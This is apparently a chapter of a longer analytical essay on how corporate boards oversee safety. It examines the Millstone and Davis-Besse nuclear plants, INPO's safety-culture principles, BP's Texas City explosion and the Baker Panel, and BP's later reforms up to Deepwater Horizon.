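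In *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (2005), the economists Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal argued that executives cut nuclear spending to prepare for a more competitive electricity market, and that the cuts led to the shutdown. According to POGO, the NRC's chair, Shirley Ann Jackson, warned in April 1996 that competition might push utilities to cut spending enough to compromise safety. But cost pressure can't be the whole explanation, because other American utilities faced similar competition in the 1990s and most of them did not have to shut all their reactors.

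The treatment of dissent helps explain the difference. An engineer who warns that a cut has gone too far can prevent serious harm, but only if managers listen. The executives cutting costs at Millstone had also weakened one of their best sources of information about whether the cuts were safe.

The record is much clearer about the managers than about the trustees. Some warnings were public. The NRC had fined the company in 1993 for harassing another engineer, Paul Blanch, who had raised a safety concern. A trustee could have asked how many other engineers had similar complaints and what had happened to them. The trustees seem to have formed a nuclear committee only in 1996, when the plant was already in serious trouble.

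The executives' failure at Millstone was mainly one of will, since Galatis had repeatedly told his managers about the problem. The board's failure is harder to classify. The trustees had no nuclear committee, and so no obvious group to take up the matter, which suggests a failure of structure. But the 1993 fine gave them enough information to start asking questions, which they could have done without a committee.

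### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a single reactor on Lake Erie in Ohio, belonged to FirstEnergy. Its cooling water contained boric acid, because boron absorbs neutrons and so helps control the chain reaction. A thick steel head closes the top of the reactor vessel, with nozzles through it for the control rods to move in and out. When a nozzle cracked, water escaped and left boric acid on top of the head. The stainless steel lining inside the vessel resists boric acid, but the ordinary steel of the head does not, and the acid ate into it over several years.

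In March 2002, workers repairing the nozzle found a cavity about the size of a football where the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only the lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure, and it was not designed to do so alone. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through its lid, and the emergency cooling system would have had to prevent a meltdown.

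Staff had seen several signs of the leak. They found boric acid on the head during refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000, and did not remove all of it. By 2000 some of the deposits were red with rust. Boric acid also clogged the air coolers in the containment building, and staff had to keep changing the filters of the building's radiation monitors because rust clogged them. Engineers had proposed cutting larger openings in the structure around the head so that people could inspect and clean the head properly, but managers repeatedly postponed the work.

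Each sign could have had a harmless explanation, and different people dealt with the head, the coolers and the filters. An indicator for any one of them might have shown only a minor maintenance problem. Someone had to consider the signs together and ask where the rust was coming from.

In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors about their inspections. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year, but FirstEnergy persuaded them to let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the staff had made that decision largely to reduce the company's financial losses.

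The NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer, so a directors' committee that read the agency's findings carefully would have been reassured. Regulators also depend heavily on what operators tell them. POGO, citing congressional auditors, notes that plant operators, rather than the NRC, first identified all 16 significant events the agency reported for 1993.

FirstEnergy's own investigators blamed managers for focusing on production and doing the minimum needed to satisfy regulators. They also found that incentive pay for senior staff rewarded production more than safety. A manager who kept the reactor shut for another week to clean the head would have given up output that counted towards a bonus. It is hard to know how much bonuses influenced any one decision.

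FirstEnergy's board appears to have had a nuclear committee before the discovery, so the failure did not come from lacking one. The reactor restarted in March 2004, after two years and about $600 million in repairs and replacement power. By then the company had replaced many of the plant's senior managers and given safety more weight in incentive pay. It had also appointed a vice president for oversight with direct access to the board's nuclear committee. This addressed a weakness in the original arrangement, because directors could now hear from someone whose job did not depend on the plant's output.

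For the directors, Davis-Besse looks mainly like a failure of information. The evidence was at the plant, but no one had assembled it into a warning, and the NRC's good opinion of the plant was reassuring. Among managers it was also a failure of will, because they saw the deposits and put off the work that would have revealed their source. The board bears some responsibility for that too, since directors don't need to understand corrosion to find out what a bonus scheme rewards.

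### What INPO asked of boards in 2004

INPO cited the discovery at Davis-Besse as one reason for publishing *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004). *Principles* defined safety culture as the values and behaviour, modelled by leaders and adopted by staff, that make nuclear safety the overriding priority. An advisory group of 17 people, 13 of them current or retired utility managers, helped write the eight principles. One of these managers came from Perry, FirstEnergy's other nuclear plant in Ohio. Another, Dhiaa Jamil, was running a Duke plant at the time. He joined Constellation's board in 2023, and the company called his nuclear experience invaluable.

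Most of the principles concern plant staff and their managers, but several apply to directors. The company should define responsibility for nuclear safety in writing for every position from the board down. Board members and executives should visit plants to judge how well managers are doing, and should periodically hear the results of internal and independent oversight. Incentive schemes for senior managers should favour long-term safety and performance.

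INPO expects more of executives. They should be the leading advocates of safety, back operators who choose the cautious course, and give reviewers complete and accurate information. They should also make sure staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation, which Millstone's managers had failed to do. INPO also wants decision-makers to distinguish what is prudent from what the rules allow. Managers at Davis-Besse had aimed for what the rules allowed.

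Two other recommendations fit Davis-Besse closely. The first is that staff should periodically analyse anomalies together as well as one at a time, which might have helped them connect the clogged filters with the deposits on the head. A board could support this with a standing request for a short list of unexplained problems that have recurred at the same plant, in any system. The second is that leaders should beware of relying on a narrow set of performance indicators.

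The principles are less helpful about how bad news should reach directors. INPO describes the line organisation, starting with the chief executive, as the primary source of information and the only source of direction, and says oversight committees and outside advisers must not weaken its authority. Pate had made a similar argument at Peach Bottom, and operators do need to know whose orders to follow. But a board that gets its information mainly through the chief executive is in the same position as Philadelphia Electric's directors before the shutdown. INPO partly addresses this by asking for briefings on oversight results, but it doesn't specify who should give them or whether the chief executive should be present. It also doesn't ask boards to set up a nuclear oversight committee.

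Companies can adopt the principles without following them. TVA's company policy, *Commitment To Nuclear Safety*, repeats them almost word for word, and TVA's board had a nuclear committee from 2010. Yet in 2016, as TVA prepared to start a second reactor at its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, the NRC challenged it over operators' reluctance to raise concerns. Electricity Forum's *TVA will outline changes made to limit chilling environment for nuclear safety* reports that a TVA vice president acknowledged some workers may have felt intimidated or thought managers were putting production ahead of safety. TVA agreed that the working environment in the plant's operations department did not match its values, and promised to find out why.

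## 1999 to 2007: BP's board, Texas City and the Baker Panel

BP's board had a safety committee years before the explosion at the company's Texas City refinery. Its Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee, the forerunner of the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee (SEEAC), received a management report on health, safety, security and the environment for every year from 1999 to 2005. The lack of a committee therefore can't explain what went wrong at BP, as it partly does at Millstone. The directors read about process safety every year but did not learn how bad things were.

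BP had five refineries in the United States: Texas City, Carson in California, Cherry Point in Washington, Toledo in Ohio and Whiting in Indiana. Texas City, which had more than two-fifths of the workforce, came to BP through its merger with the American oil company Amoco at the end of 1998.

### The explosion of 23 March 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers at Texas City were restarting a unit that made components for high-octane petrol. For about three hours, operators added flammable liquid to a tall distillation tower without draining any. The tower's level transmitter and some of its alarms did not work properly, and the tower overflowed. Its relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel that catches such discharges. The drum also overfilled, liquid poured out of its stack, which was open to the air, and the vapour ignited.

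The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The agency (CSB) investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines. The dead were all in or near trailers, some of them only 121 feet from the release. BP had put the trailers there for contractors doing maintenance elsewhere in the refinery, so most of the people in them had no part in the restart. The refinery had done a safety review before placing the trailers.

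Many of the faults were old. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Urgent Recommendation* (2005), managers had signed a work order on 10 March acknowledging that the level transmitter needed repair, but put off the repair until after the restart. Most of the tower's 17 start-ups between April 2000 and March 2005 had involved abnormally high levels and pressures, but nobody investigated them as near misses.

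Refineries can connect drums like this one to a flare, which burns the vapour off safely. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe, but then dropped the citation. Amoco replaced the drum with an identical one in 1997, although its own standards recommended connecting a replacement to a flare. Between 1995 and the accident, the drum released flammable vapour clouds at ground level four times, but none ignited.

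No one could expect a board to know about one broken transmitter, but abnormal start-ups and vapour releases were frequent enough to count. A company that counted them at every refinery would have had some warning before a major accident happened.

### Grangemouth and the warnings that followed

Five years earlier, BP's complex at Grangemouth in Scotland had suffered a power failure, a burst steam main and a fire within two weeks in May and June 2000. Nobody was killed or seriously hurt, which the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, put down to luck. It concluded that managers at the site and at group level had not noticed declining performance early enough, partly because they drew the wrong conclusions from injury rates. BP agreed, and told the regulator that such rates could give a false sense of security.

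A BP task force produced more than 800 recommendations for Grangemouth, but few of the wider lessons reached other sites. A senior manager then at another British refinery recalled that most of the lessons he heard about concerned only one of the three Grangemouth incidents. Baker and colleagues concluded that BP had largely treated the incidents as separate events and had made no sustained effort to apply the lessons in the United States. They called this a missed opportunity, but did not claim that a better response would have prevented the Texas City explosion.

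Texas City had many warnings of its own. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes a 2002 study that warned of a major accident at the site and a 2003 internal audit that found its infrastructure and assets in poor condition. In 2004 the refinery had two fatal accidents and a furnace fire that led to an order for local residents to stay indoors. Late that year the refinery's leaders told supervisors that it was not a safe place to work, and their plan for 2005 listed a fatal accident there as a key risk.

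Some bad news also reached the top of the company. At a meeting in June 2003, the group chief executive and his colleagues heard the results of an outside review of BP's compliance with US health, safety and environmental law. The consultants found improvement since their first review in 2000, but judged BP's systems less developed than its competitors'. They attributed this partly to management not having asked for results on compliance. The review was a weaker warning than the studies at Texas City because it was not specifically about process safety, but the executives could still have asked what else they had not been told.

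### How the CSB got BP to commission a panel

On 28 July 2005, four months after the explosion, the Texas City refinery had a major hydrogen fire. On 10 August another unit failed and residents again had to stay indoors. A week later the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) issued the first of three urgent recommendations arising from the March accident. Its rules allow urgent recommendations before an investigation is finished if it sees an imminent hazard. The CSB asked BP's board to commission an independent panel on the company's safety culture and its oversight of safety at its North American refineries. The CSB wanted the panel to have an outside chair, employee representatives, and experts from fields such as aviation, space exploration, nuclear energy and the submarine service.

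BP announced the panel in October 2005. Its 11 members were:

- James Baker, the chair and a former secretary of state;
- Frank "Skip" Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from 1996 to 2004 and now headed the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association;
- Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a pioneer of software safety, who had been a consultant to the investigation of the *Columbia* space shuttle accident;
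- Glenn Erwin, who monitored refinery safety for the United Steelworkers union and had worked at the chemical plant in Texas City;
- Isadore Rosenthal, a former member of the CSB;
- Dennis Hendershot, a process safety engineer;
- Paul Tebo, a former head of safety at DuPont;
- Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive from ConocoPhillips;
- Douglas Wiegmann, a psychologist who studied human error in accidents;
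- Slade Gorton, a former senator who had served on the 9/11 Commission;
- Sharon Priest, a former Arkansas secretary of state.

The CSB had addressed its recommendation to the board, but John Browne, BP's group chief executive, commissioned the panel under authority the board had delegated to him. He also appointed its members and judged whether any of them had a conflict of interest, even though the panel would be examining his own work. The charter gave the panel some protection. BP had to pay for the work and could correct factual errors, but the panel controlled its final text, and only a majority of the panel could remove a member.

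The panel examined how BP oversaw safety at all five refineries. Its charter also barred it from assigning blame for past events or duplicating the CSB's search for the causes of the explosion.

The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, held a public meeting near each refinery and reviewed over 340,000 pages of documents. BP's lawyers attended interviews with executives and senior refinery managers, but neither they nor the union attended interviews with hourly workers. The panel surveyed the workforce anonymously, and 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors replied. At Texas City, 29% of operators disagreed that workers were told the results of investigations into accidents and near misses, compared with 3% at Cherry Point.

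Technical consultants reviewed four of the refineries and relied partly on another auditor's work at Texas City. Their most telling discovery was at Whiting, where some relief valves had a rupture disk beneath them, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure difference. If pressure builds up between the disk and the valve, the pressure in the vessel must rise further than the designers intended before the disk bursts. The consultants found such pressure, and then found that BP's own operators had recorded it in two years of quarterly logs for seven of the eight disks on one tower. BP fixed the problem quickly once the consultants pointed it out.

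All this evidence came from BP. The panel had no comparable survey or technical review from any other refiner, so it could not say whether BP was better or worse than its competitors.

### What the directors read

The annual reports to the board committee discussed process safety at some length. They also reported injury rates, which kept improving. The table compares these rates with the number of unplanned leaks at Texas City, which the reports did not include.

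| Year | Process safety in the report to directors | Injury figures in the same report | Leaks at Texas City |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Grangemouth incidents; process safety among three key risks | Rate of injuries causing days off work down 17% | Not available |
| 2001 | Equipment failure a continuing "high risk issue"; costly outage at Texas City | Steady improvement since 1997 | Not available |
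| 2002 | Toxic releases at three refineries; plan to track leaks and overdue inspections | Rate of injuries causing days off work down 20% | 399 |
| 2003 | New safety standard applied inconsistently | Injury frequency down 16% | 493 |
| 2004 | No real improvement in tolerance of rule-breaking | Injury frequency down 6% | 607 |

Leaks at Texas City rose by 52% in two years, while injury figures for BP as a whole improved. Better reporting may account for some of the increase in leaks, but a director who saw the counts would still have had good reason to ask about the refinery.

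In the 2002 report, managers told the directors that they would monitor and report two new measures, leaks and overdue inspections. The next year's report contained neither, and later reports did not discuss them. Even a director with no knowledge of refining could have compared the two reports and asked where the figures were.

The 2003 report did include a total for serious process incidents across BP, which had fallen from 63 to 37. Less severe incidents with high potential for harm had fallen from 477 to 402. Baker and colleagues thought citing these falls showed a lack of understanding, because process accidents are too infrequent for a change from one year to the next to mean much. But chance would produce a change as large as either of these only about once in a hundred times, if incidents occur independently and the underlying rate stays the same. Stronger objections are that staff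 may have reported fewer incidents, and that a company-wide total can fall while one refinery gets worse.

The annual reports were also slow to appear. The 2002 report came out in mid-2003, and the 2004 report was finished only after the explosion. At the time of the explosion, the latest report available to the directors covered 2003, so they could not have learned from it that leaks at Texas City had passed 600, even if managers had kept their promise.

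In July 2006, nearly 16 months after the explosion, management sent the committee its report for 2005. In it, management told the directors that BP's performance, excluding Texas City, was consistent with its historical trend of improvement.

### How merged figures hid individual refineries

Each refinery manager wrote an annual safety report. BP's refining business combined the five American reports with those from its other refineries. The Refining and Marketing segment then combined the refining report with those from its other operations, and the result no longer included figures for individual refineries. Group staff merged the segments' reports into one for the directors.

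An average can hide both a bad refinery and the fact that it is getting worse. Suppose five refineries each have 1,000 inspections due. Four have 10 overdue each, or 1%, and the fifth has 160, or 16%. The company-wide rate is 4%, which would be within a 5% limit.

The next year, the four good refineries clear their backlogs, and the fifth's grows to 200. The company still reports 4% overdue. A director looking at the trend would conclude that nothing had changed, even though the overdue share at the most dangerous refinery had risen from 16% to 20%.

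Combining the refineries' figures with those of other businesses makes the problem even harder to see. If the company had four other divisions, each with 5,000 inspections due and 1% overdue, the total would be 400 overdue out of 25,000, or 1.6%.

BP's directors had even less information than those in the example. The refining business's 2005 report included eight measures, four on injuries and driving and four on the environment. The segment's report included 11, but only two were relevant to process safety. One counted oil spills of more than a barrel, and the other covered whether staff had completed their assigned actions. Neither report included overdue inspections, so the directors had no average to question.

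Separate figures would not have been enough, because the refineries counted overdue inspections differently. At the end of 2005, Toledo reported 1,803 overdue pipe inspections and Carson reported 363. But Toledo counted each point where staff measure the thickness of a pipe wall, while Carson counted whole piping systems, each of which can contain hundreds of such points. Whiting counted both ways, and had 250 overdue systems and 51,870 overdue points. Cherry Point reported almost no overdue inspections in six years, yet the panel's consultants found several vessels and numerous pipes there that were overdue for inspection. The panel doubted Cherry Point's figures, although it thought highly of the refinery's safety culture.

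BP's auditors also reported late inspections or tests at one or more of its American refineries in every year from 2000 to 2005. The company did not review those audits together to look for a common cause until 2006. Before then, managers could treat each audit's findings as a local problem.

### The finding on the board

The Baker Panel described a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's process safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked. It found that the board "has not ensured, as a best practice," that management had set up an integrated, comprehensive and effective process safety management system at the five refineries.

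The words "as a best practice" softened the criticism. The panel was judging the directors against a standard of excellence, not their legal duties, and it said it did not believe they had broken the law. It also saw nothing to suggest that anyone at BP, from directors to hourly workers, had acted in bad faith. The panel found that executives and refining managers had not ensured such a system either, but it left the phrase about best practice out of that finding. Management was responsible for building the system, and the board was responsible for making sure that management did so.

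The Baker Panel found that BP's board had not ensured that the company's process safety system worked, mostly on the grounds that the system had not worked. By that standard, a board fails whenever its managers do, however carefully it oversees them. The finding is therefore a poor guide to what the directors should have done differently.

It also rested on limited evidence about the directors. The panel had no direct contact with the board. It saw the committee's annual reports and parts of some of its minutes, heard a presentation from the company secretary, and asked executives about the board's role. This was enough to establish what managers told the committee, but much less useful for establishing what directors asked in reply.

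The reports support a narrower criticism. Managers promised the committee two useful measures and did not deliver them, and the committee apparently did not make them. The reports for 2002 and 2003 both said that parts of the company were not following its own safety rules, so by the 2003 report directors had grounds to doubt that management's remedies were working. The main failure, as at Davis-Besse, was that directors lacked information, but they could have discovered part of the problem from what they already had.

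As a fuller standard, the panel suggested that BP's board consider seven principles from a 2006 report for the Health and Safety Executive. Under these principles, among other things, directors should understand the main safety issues in their business, at least one director should oversee and challenge how the board governs safety, and non-executives should help design executives' safety incentives. The original principles concerned occupational health and safety, but the panel replaced that term with "process safety" throughout. This is a little surprising, because the panel had put so much effort into separating the two. The advice on governance probably carries over, but the panel offered no evidence that boards that followed it had fewer explosions.

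### What the panel told the board to do

Several of the panel's ten recommendations would change what reached the directors. It recommended that BP develop leading and lagging indicators within six months, because a long search for perfect ones would do more harm than good. Directors would see trends for each refinery and for all of them together, as well as reports of overdue safety actions, which would show whether managers kept their promises.

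As a temporary lagging indicator, the panel proposed a process incident index. A refinery counts its fires, explosions, hazardous releases and process-related injuries, with each death counting as ten. It multiplies the total by 200,000 and divides by the hours worked, as companies do for injury rates. In the panel's example, a plant with 400 employees has 10 fires, 9 releases, 3 injuries and a death:

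$$\frac{10 + 9 + 3 + 10}{800{,}000} \times 200{,}000 = 8.0$$

The injuries and the death alone would give an ordinary injury rate of 1.0. If the same fires and releases hurt nobody, they would add nothing to that rate, but the index would still be 4.75. However, the index gives very different events the same weight. It counts a short circuit in a 120-volt switch as one fire, the same as a blaze that destroys a unit without injuring anyone, so a board would also need a list of the worst events.

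The panel wanted BP's auditors to check what happened in the refinery as well as whether the right procedures existed, and it wanted some audit teams to come from outside the company. It also wanted executives to be told when a refinery missed a deadline for fixing a problem, and told again if it missed the extended deadline. This would help with repeated findings about late inspections, because a manager could no longer renegotiate a date without executives knowing.

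The panel also recommended that a significant part of the pay of refining managers and supervisors, and of the variable pay of other refinery workers, depend on process safety. Major accidents are too rare to measure performance on their own, so the panel preferred targets such as closing gaps between a refinery's practices and the company's standards by a set date.

In its ninth recommendation, the panel called on BP's board to oversee the reforms itself, hire an independent monitor to report to it every year for at least five years, and publish the monitor's reports. BP was also to report on process safety as prominently as it did on injuries and the environment. Publication would let outsiders see whether the figures were improving, whereas INPO kept its ratings of nuclear plants confidential. The panel nonetheless admired INPO and suggested that BP learn from it in trying to lead the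 refining industry on process safety.

The panel was less definite about expertise on the board. Its recommendation on process safety knowledge covered everyone from contractors to top executives, but not directors. Elsewhere the panel told the board to assess what resources it needed to challenge management's account of process safety, and said the board might need more expertise. The board could have met that request by hiring an adviser.

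### Why the CSB was harsher

In March 2007, two months after the panel reported, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board published its findings and placed much more of the responsibility at the top of the company than the panel had. It concluded that cost-cutting, a failure to invest and production pressure from BP's group executives had damaged process safety at Texas City. After the Amoco merger, BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. For 2005, refining executives wanted another 25% cut. The manager of Texas City argued that this was too deep, and less than half of the cut was restored.

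The CSB also found that the board had not effectively overseen BP's safety culture or its programmes for preventing major accidents. No director was responsible for checking those programmes, and none had a professional background in refining or process safety. The agency called on BP to appoint a director with that background.

Baker and colleagues had been much more cautious about the role of money. They said they had not found enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources from safety projects to save money, but they believed the company had not always provided adequate resources for process safety.

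The two conclusions are compatible because the panel considered whether BP had deliberately withheld money from safety, while the CSB considered what effects the cuts had. An executive who orders every refinery to cut its costs by a quarter may not intend to cancel any safety projects, and may never learn which ones the refineries cancelled. The order can still leave a plant with worn-out equipment and too few experienced staff.

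The panel was also poorly placed to determine the intent behind any budget cuts. Its charter barred it from assigning blame, it could not compel anyone to produce documents, and nobody it interviewed was under oath. The panel believed that BP had acted in good faith, and BP did hand over everything it had given to the people suing it over the explosion. But BP said that separate budgets for process safety were generally not available. It also withheld a small number of documents it considered sensitive, mostly on pay, finance, budgets and competition, although it described some of their contents orally.

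The CSB's task was to find the causes of the accident, and it could issue subpoenas. Federal law bars the use of its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The panel's conclusions had no such protection, and BP was facing lawsuits over the explosion, which helps explain why the panel's report contains so many warnings against reading it as a legal judgement.

BP's own investigators, led by the executive John Mogford, offered a third explanation. They thought people at Texas City tolerated high risks largely because managers and workers were poor at recognising hazards. This and the CSB's account could both be true, since managers who do not see a hazard are less likely to object when a budget cut makes it worse. But it does not fit the refinery's leaders, who had said in writing that someone might be killed there.

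The lack of a process safety expert on the board probably mattered, but it is hard to say how much. An expert would have been more likely to distrust the injury rates and to insist on leak figures for each refinery. Yet BP's executives had already told a regulator that injury rates could mislead, and they kept sending those rates to the board. Any director could have asked for the two measures that management had promised in 2003, and an expert who did not ask would have had little more information than the other directors.

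## 2007 to 2026: BP's board reforms and the accidents that tested them

BP promised to carry out all ten of the Baker Panel's recommendations. It was much slower to respond to the CSB's request for a director with a background in refining and process safety. For several years the board relied instead on an expert adviser who was not a director.

### A monitor for five refineries

BP announced in May 2007 that its board had appointed L. Duane Wilson, a member of the Baker Panel, as its independent monitor (BP, 2007). Wilson had joined the oil company Conoco in 1962, managed its process engineering and retired as a vice president of ConocoPhillips. He would serve for at least five years and report annually on how BP was carrying out the panel's recommendations at its five American refineries. He reported to the chair of SEEAC, the board committee that had replaced BP's earlier safety committee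 in 2006.

Because Wilson had helped write the recommendations, he was well placed to notice if BP skipped one, but less so to notice if one was mistaken or if the panel had missed something. His remit also excluded BP's refineries in other countries, its drilling and its pipelines.

SEEAC's public report was to be based on Wilson's assessment but would not necessarily use his own words, so the directors had some control over how outsiders learned of problems that the directors were supposed to be fixing.

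The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes several other changes. After hiring Wilson, BP created the Orange Book, a quarterly set of safety indicators for senior executives and the board. Before the Texas City explosion, the directors had relied on an annual report that arrived months late. BP also formed a Group Operational Risk Committee at the top of its management and gave SEEAC a wider role and more authority over health and safety risks.

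### The director BP did not appoint

The CSB had asked for a non-executive director with "specific professional expertise and experience in refinery operations and process safety", who would also sit on the safety committee. Wilson had that experience, but he had no vote on the board and was appointed for a fixed term.

In October 2009 the CSB's chairman, Bresland (2009), said that BP had still not adopted the recommendation, which he considered particularly important. When the Deepwater Horizon accident happened six months later, none of BP's independent directors had a background in refining and process safety, and none of SEEAC's independent members had worked in offshore drilling.

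The U.S. Chemical Safety Board argued that directors without this experience might depend entirely on a company employee to tell them what was missing from the Orange Book. This was less of a problem in refining, where they could ask Wilson, but they had no equivalent adviser on drilling.

On 25 May 2016, more than nine years after issuing the recommendation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) closed it as an "acceptable alternative action". According to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, BP had agreed with the spirit of the request, and by then SEEAC and senior managers regularly reviewed process safety indicators, several directors with relevant backgrounds had joined BP's board, and an independent refining expert advised the committee.

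Five weeks earlier, the CSB's Macondo report had criticised BP for resisting the same recommendation. The two positions are compatible, because the report was about the board of April 2010 and the CSB took account of later directors when it closed the recommendation. But BP had met the intent of the recommendation without following it exactly. In March 2018, according to BP (2018), SEEAC's members included a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, a professor of mechanical engineering and former chief executives from mining, power and engineering. None of them had made a career in refining, though the chair, Alan Boeckmann, had run Fluor, an engineering contractor that builds refineries.

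By then the committee had gained a drilling expert, Melody Meyer, who had run Chevron's business in the Gulf of Mexico. She joined in May 2017, seven years after Deepwater Horizon.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has continued to call for expert directors. Its *CSB Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors and Executives* recommends that offshore companies have at least one director with the education, experience and training to assess process safety information, and a "board champion" to raise process safety at every board meeting. The guidance is voluntary. The CSB had asked the federal offshore regulator to issue something similar, but the regulator declined because it did not think it had the authority.

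### Texas City after the explosion

Besides Wilson, a process safety expert also checked on Texas City. BP hired the expert under a settlement with OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, to audit the refinery and write three follow-up reports. According to OSHA, the expert made 228 recommendations and BP accepted 220. OSHA later alleged that BP had failed to implement four of these, all about the automatic systems that shut equipment down when a reading passes a safe limit.

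If the other 216 were complete, BP could have told its directors that it had carried out 98% of the recommendations. That figure would have been accurate but hidden a gap in some of the refinery's most important safeguards. A list of the unfinished items, with a note on what each was meant to prevent, would have been more useful.

In September 2009 OSHA complained that BP had not finished working out which alarms in each unit were critical to process safety, four years after an accident in which faulty alarms had played a part. The agency issued new citations the next month. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay a penalty of $50.6 million, the largest anyone had paid OSHA up to then, for failing to fix hazards the agency had already identified.

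Three workers died at Texas City between the explosion and early 2008. OSHA's *Timeline of Events* records that a lift crushed a contractor against a pipe rack in July 2006 and another contractor was electrocuted while working on a light circuit in June 2007. In January 2008, the top of a pressure vessel blew off and killed a BP supervisor. The first two deaths were personal safety accidents, and only the third was clearly a process safety failure.

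Other refiners also had safety problems. Bresland said in 2009 that the CSB was investigating serious refinery accidents at seven companies. One of them, at a Tesoro refinery in Salt Lake City, resembled the Texas City explosion because liquid had overfilled equipment designed only for vapour. Even so, the OSHA penalty suggests that BP's reforms did not work everywhere the company applied them, since Texas City had more outside scrutiny than any other BP refinery.

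### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* was finishing work on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the crew, and BP was in charge of the well. The crew had to seal the well so that another rig could come later to produce oil.

After contractors pumped cement into the bottom of the well, the crew lowered the pressure inside to test whether the seal would hold. Pressure built up again in the drill pipe, a sign that oil and gas were getting in. The crew and BP's supervisors on the rig accepted another explanation and decided the well had passed. They then replaced heavy drilling mud with seawater, removing much of the weight holding the oil and gas down. Gas reached the rig and exploded, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, failed to seal the well. The accident killed 11 people and injured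 17, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

Managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused time off work.

In May 2010 President Obama created the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill to find the causes. It traced most of the mistakes to management failures at BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the cement contractor. It also found that many of the decisions that increased the risk saved the companies time and money, whether or not anyone intended that. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed, among other things, a culture that focused more on personal safety and observing workers' behaviour than on preventing major accidents.

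### What BP's directors knew about drilling

SEEAC did receive safety figures on exploration and production in the Orange Book, which covered that business worldwide. Its measures also appeared in the Maroon Book, a regional report for the Gulf of Mexico. The table gives some of the Maroon Book's 2009 entries, as reported by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

| Measure, Gulf of Mexico, 2009 | Figure in the Maroon Book |
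|---|---|
| Rate of BP employee injuries causing days off work | 0 |
| Incidents with high potential for harm | 11, only one related to process safety |
| Leaks at BP's operations | 26 |
| Overdue inspections and tests | No figure |
| Major accident risk assessments completed | No figure |
| Actions from those assessments completed | No figure |

The three blank rows were for leading indicators. One was overdue inspections, which managers had promised in 2003 to report to the board committee. Six years later, the company's Gulf report still had no figure for overdue inspections.

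The Maroon Book also had no measure of kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil or gas into a well. An uncontrolled kick can become a blowout. Kicks are common enough to count, and Transocean kept annual statistics on them. At Macondo, the crew took about half an hour to notice a kick on 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggested that companies report how often kicks happen and how quickly crews respond.

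The Orange Book had no targets either. Directors could see how many leaks there had been, but not how many BP had expected or what managers would do if the number rose. It also had the same weakness as the reports on refining before 2005, because it merged figures from around the world.

In BP's 2009 annual report, published shortly before the accident, the chief executive, Tony Hayward, wrote that the company's injury rate had fallen by 20% in a year and that major incidents in refining and marketing were down 90% since 2005. He did not give the number of incidents, so the 90% figure could mean a fall from ten to one or from 100 to ten.

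### Remit or incentives?

One explanation for the accident is that BP reformed only the part of the company that the Baker Panel had examined. By the end of 2009, all of BP's refineries and 47 of its 54 exploration and production sites had moved to its new operating management system, a common set of rules for running sites safely. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the system reached the Gulf too late to help with planning the Macondo well, and that BP had not put the well through its process for assessing major accident risks. In 2008, BP's drilling managers had discussed dividing responsibility for each safeguard between the company and its rig contractors, but BP did not follow through.

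Even the CSB's 2007 recommendation was about refineries. If BP had appointed the director the agency wanted, the board would still have had no drilling expert. A refining expert might have asked why the Orange Book contained so little about the condition of safeguards, but would have been less likely to know that it should cover kicks.

The other explanation is that the reforms did not change incentives. A former BP vice president for drilling testified to "incredible pressure" to reduce costs in 2008 and 2009, while his production targets rose significantly. He cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. His successor's performance contract included several goals for containing costs but none for process safety. Cost targets reduced the 2009 operating budget by about 10%.

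These targets are hard to connect to what people on the rig decided on 20 April. The former vice president told the CSB that he had tried to stop managers from pressuring BP's supervisors at the wells. People at companies with generous budgets also misread tests.

Neither the monitor's narrow remit nor incentives are a sufficient explanation alone. Wilson's remit included Texas City, so if the narrow remit were the whole problem, the refinery should have been in much better shape by 2009. But remit and incentives are hard to separate, because the panel had recommended tying pay to process safety only for refining staff. Drilling managers kept contracts that rewarded speed and low costs partly because nobody had been asked to review those contracts.

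BP's board had appointed Wilson and could have extended his remit to drilling, or hired someone similar for it, without waiting for an accident there. Instead BP largely confined the lessons of Texas City to refineries, much as it had once confined those of Grangemouth to Scotland.

### The second round of reforms

Bob Dudley replaced Hayward as chief executive in October 2010. BP created a central Safety and Operational Risk function, with its own staff inside the operating businesses and the authority to intervene in their work. A refinery or drilling manager could no longer overrule the local safety expert by being that person's boss. But the function's head reported to Dudley, so the change gave directors less protection if a chief executive did not want to hear bad news.

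Frank Bowman, the retired admiral who had served on the Baker Panel with Wilson, joined the board and SEEAC in November 2010. Unlike Wilson, he could vote. He later led the board's oversight of BP's agreements with the US government over Deepwater Horizon. His experience of process safety came from reactors, so he still did not fit the CSB's description. But reactors, refineries and wells all depend on people noticing when one of several safeguards has stopped working.

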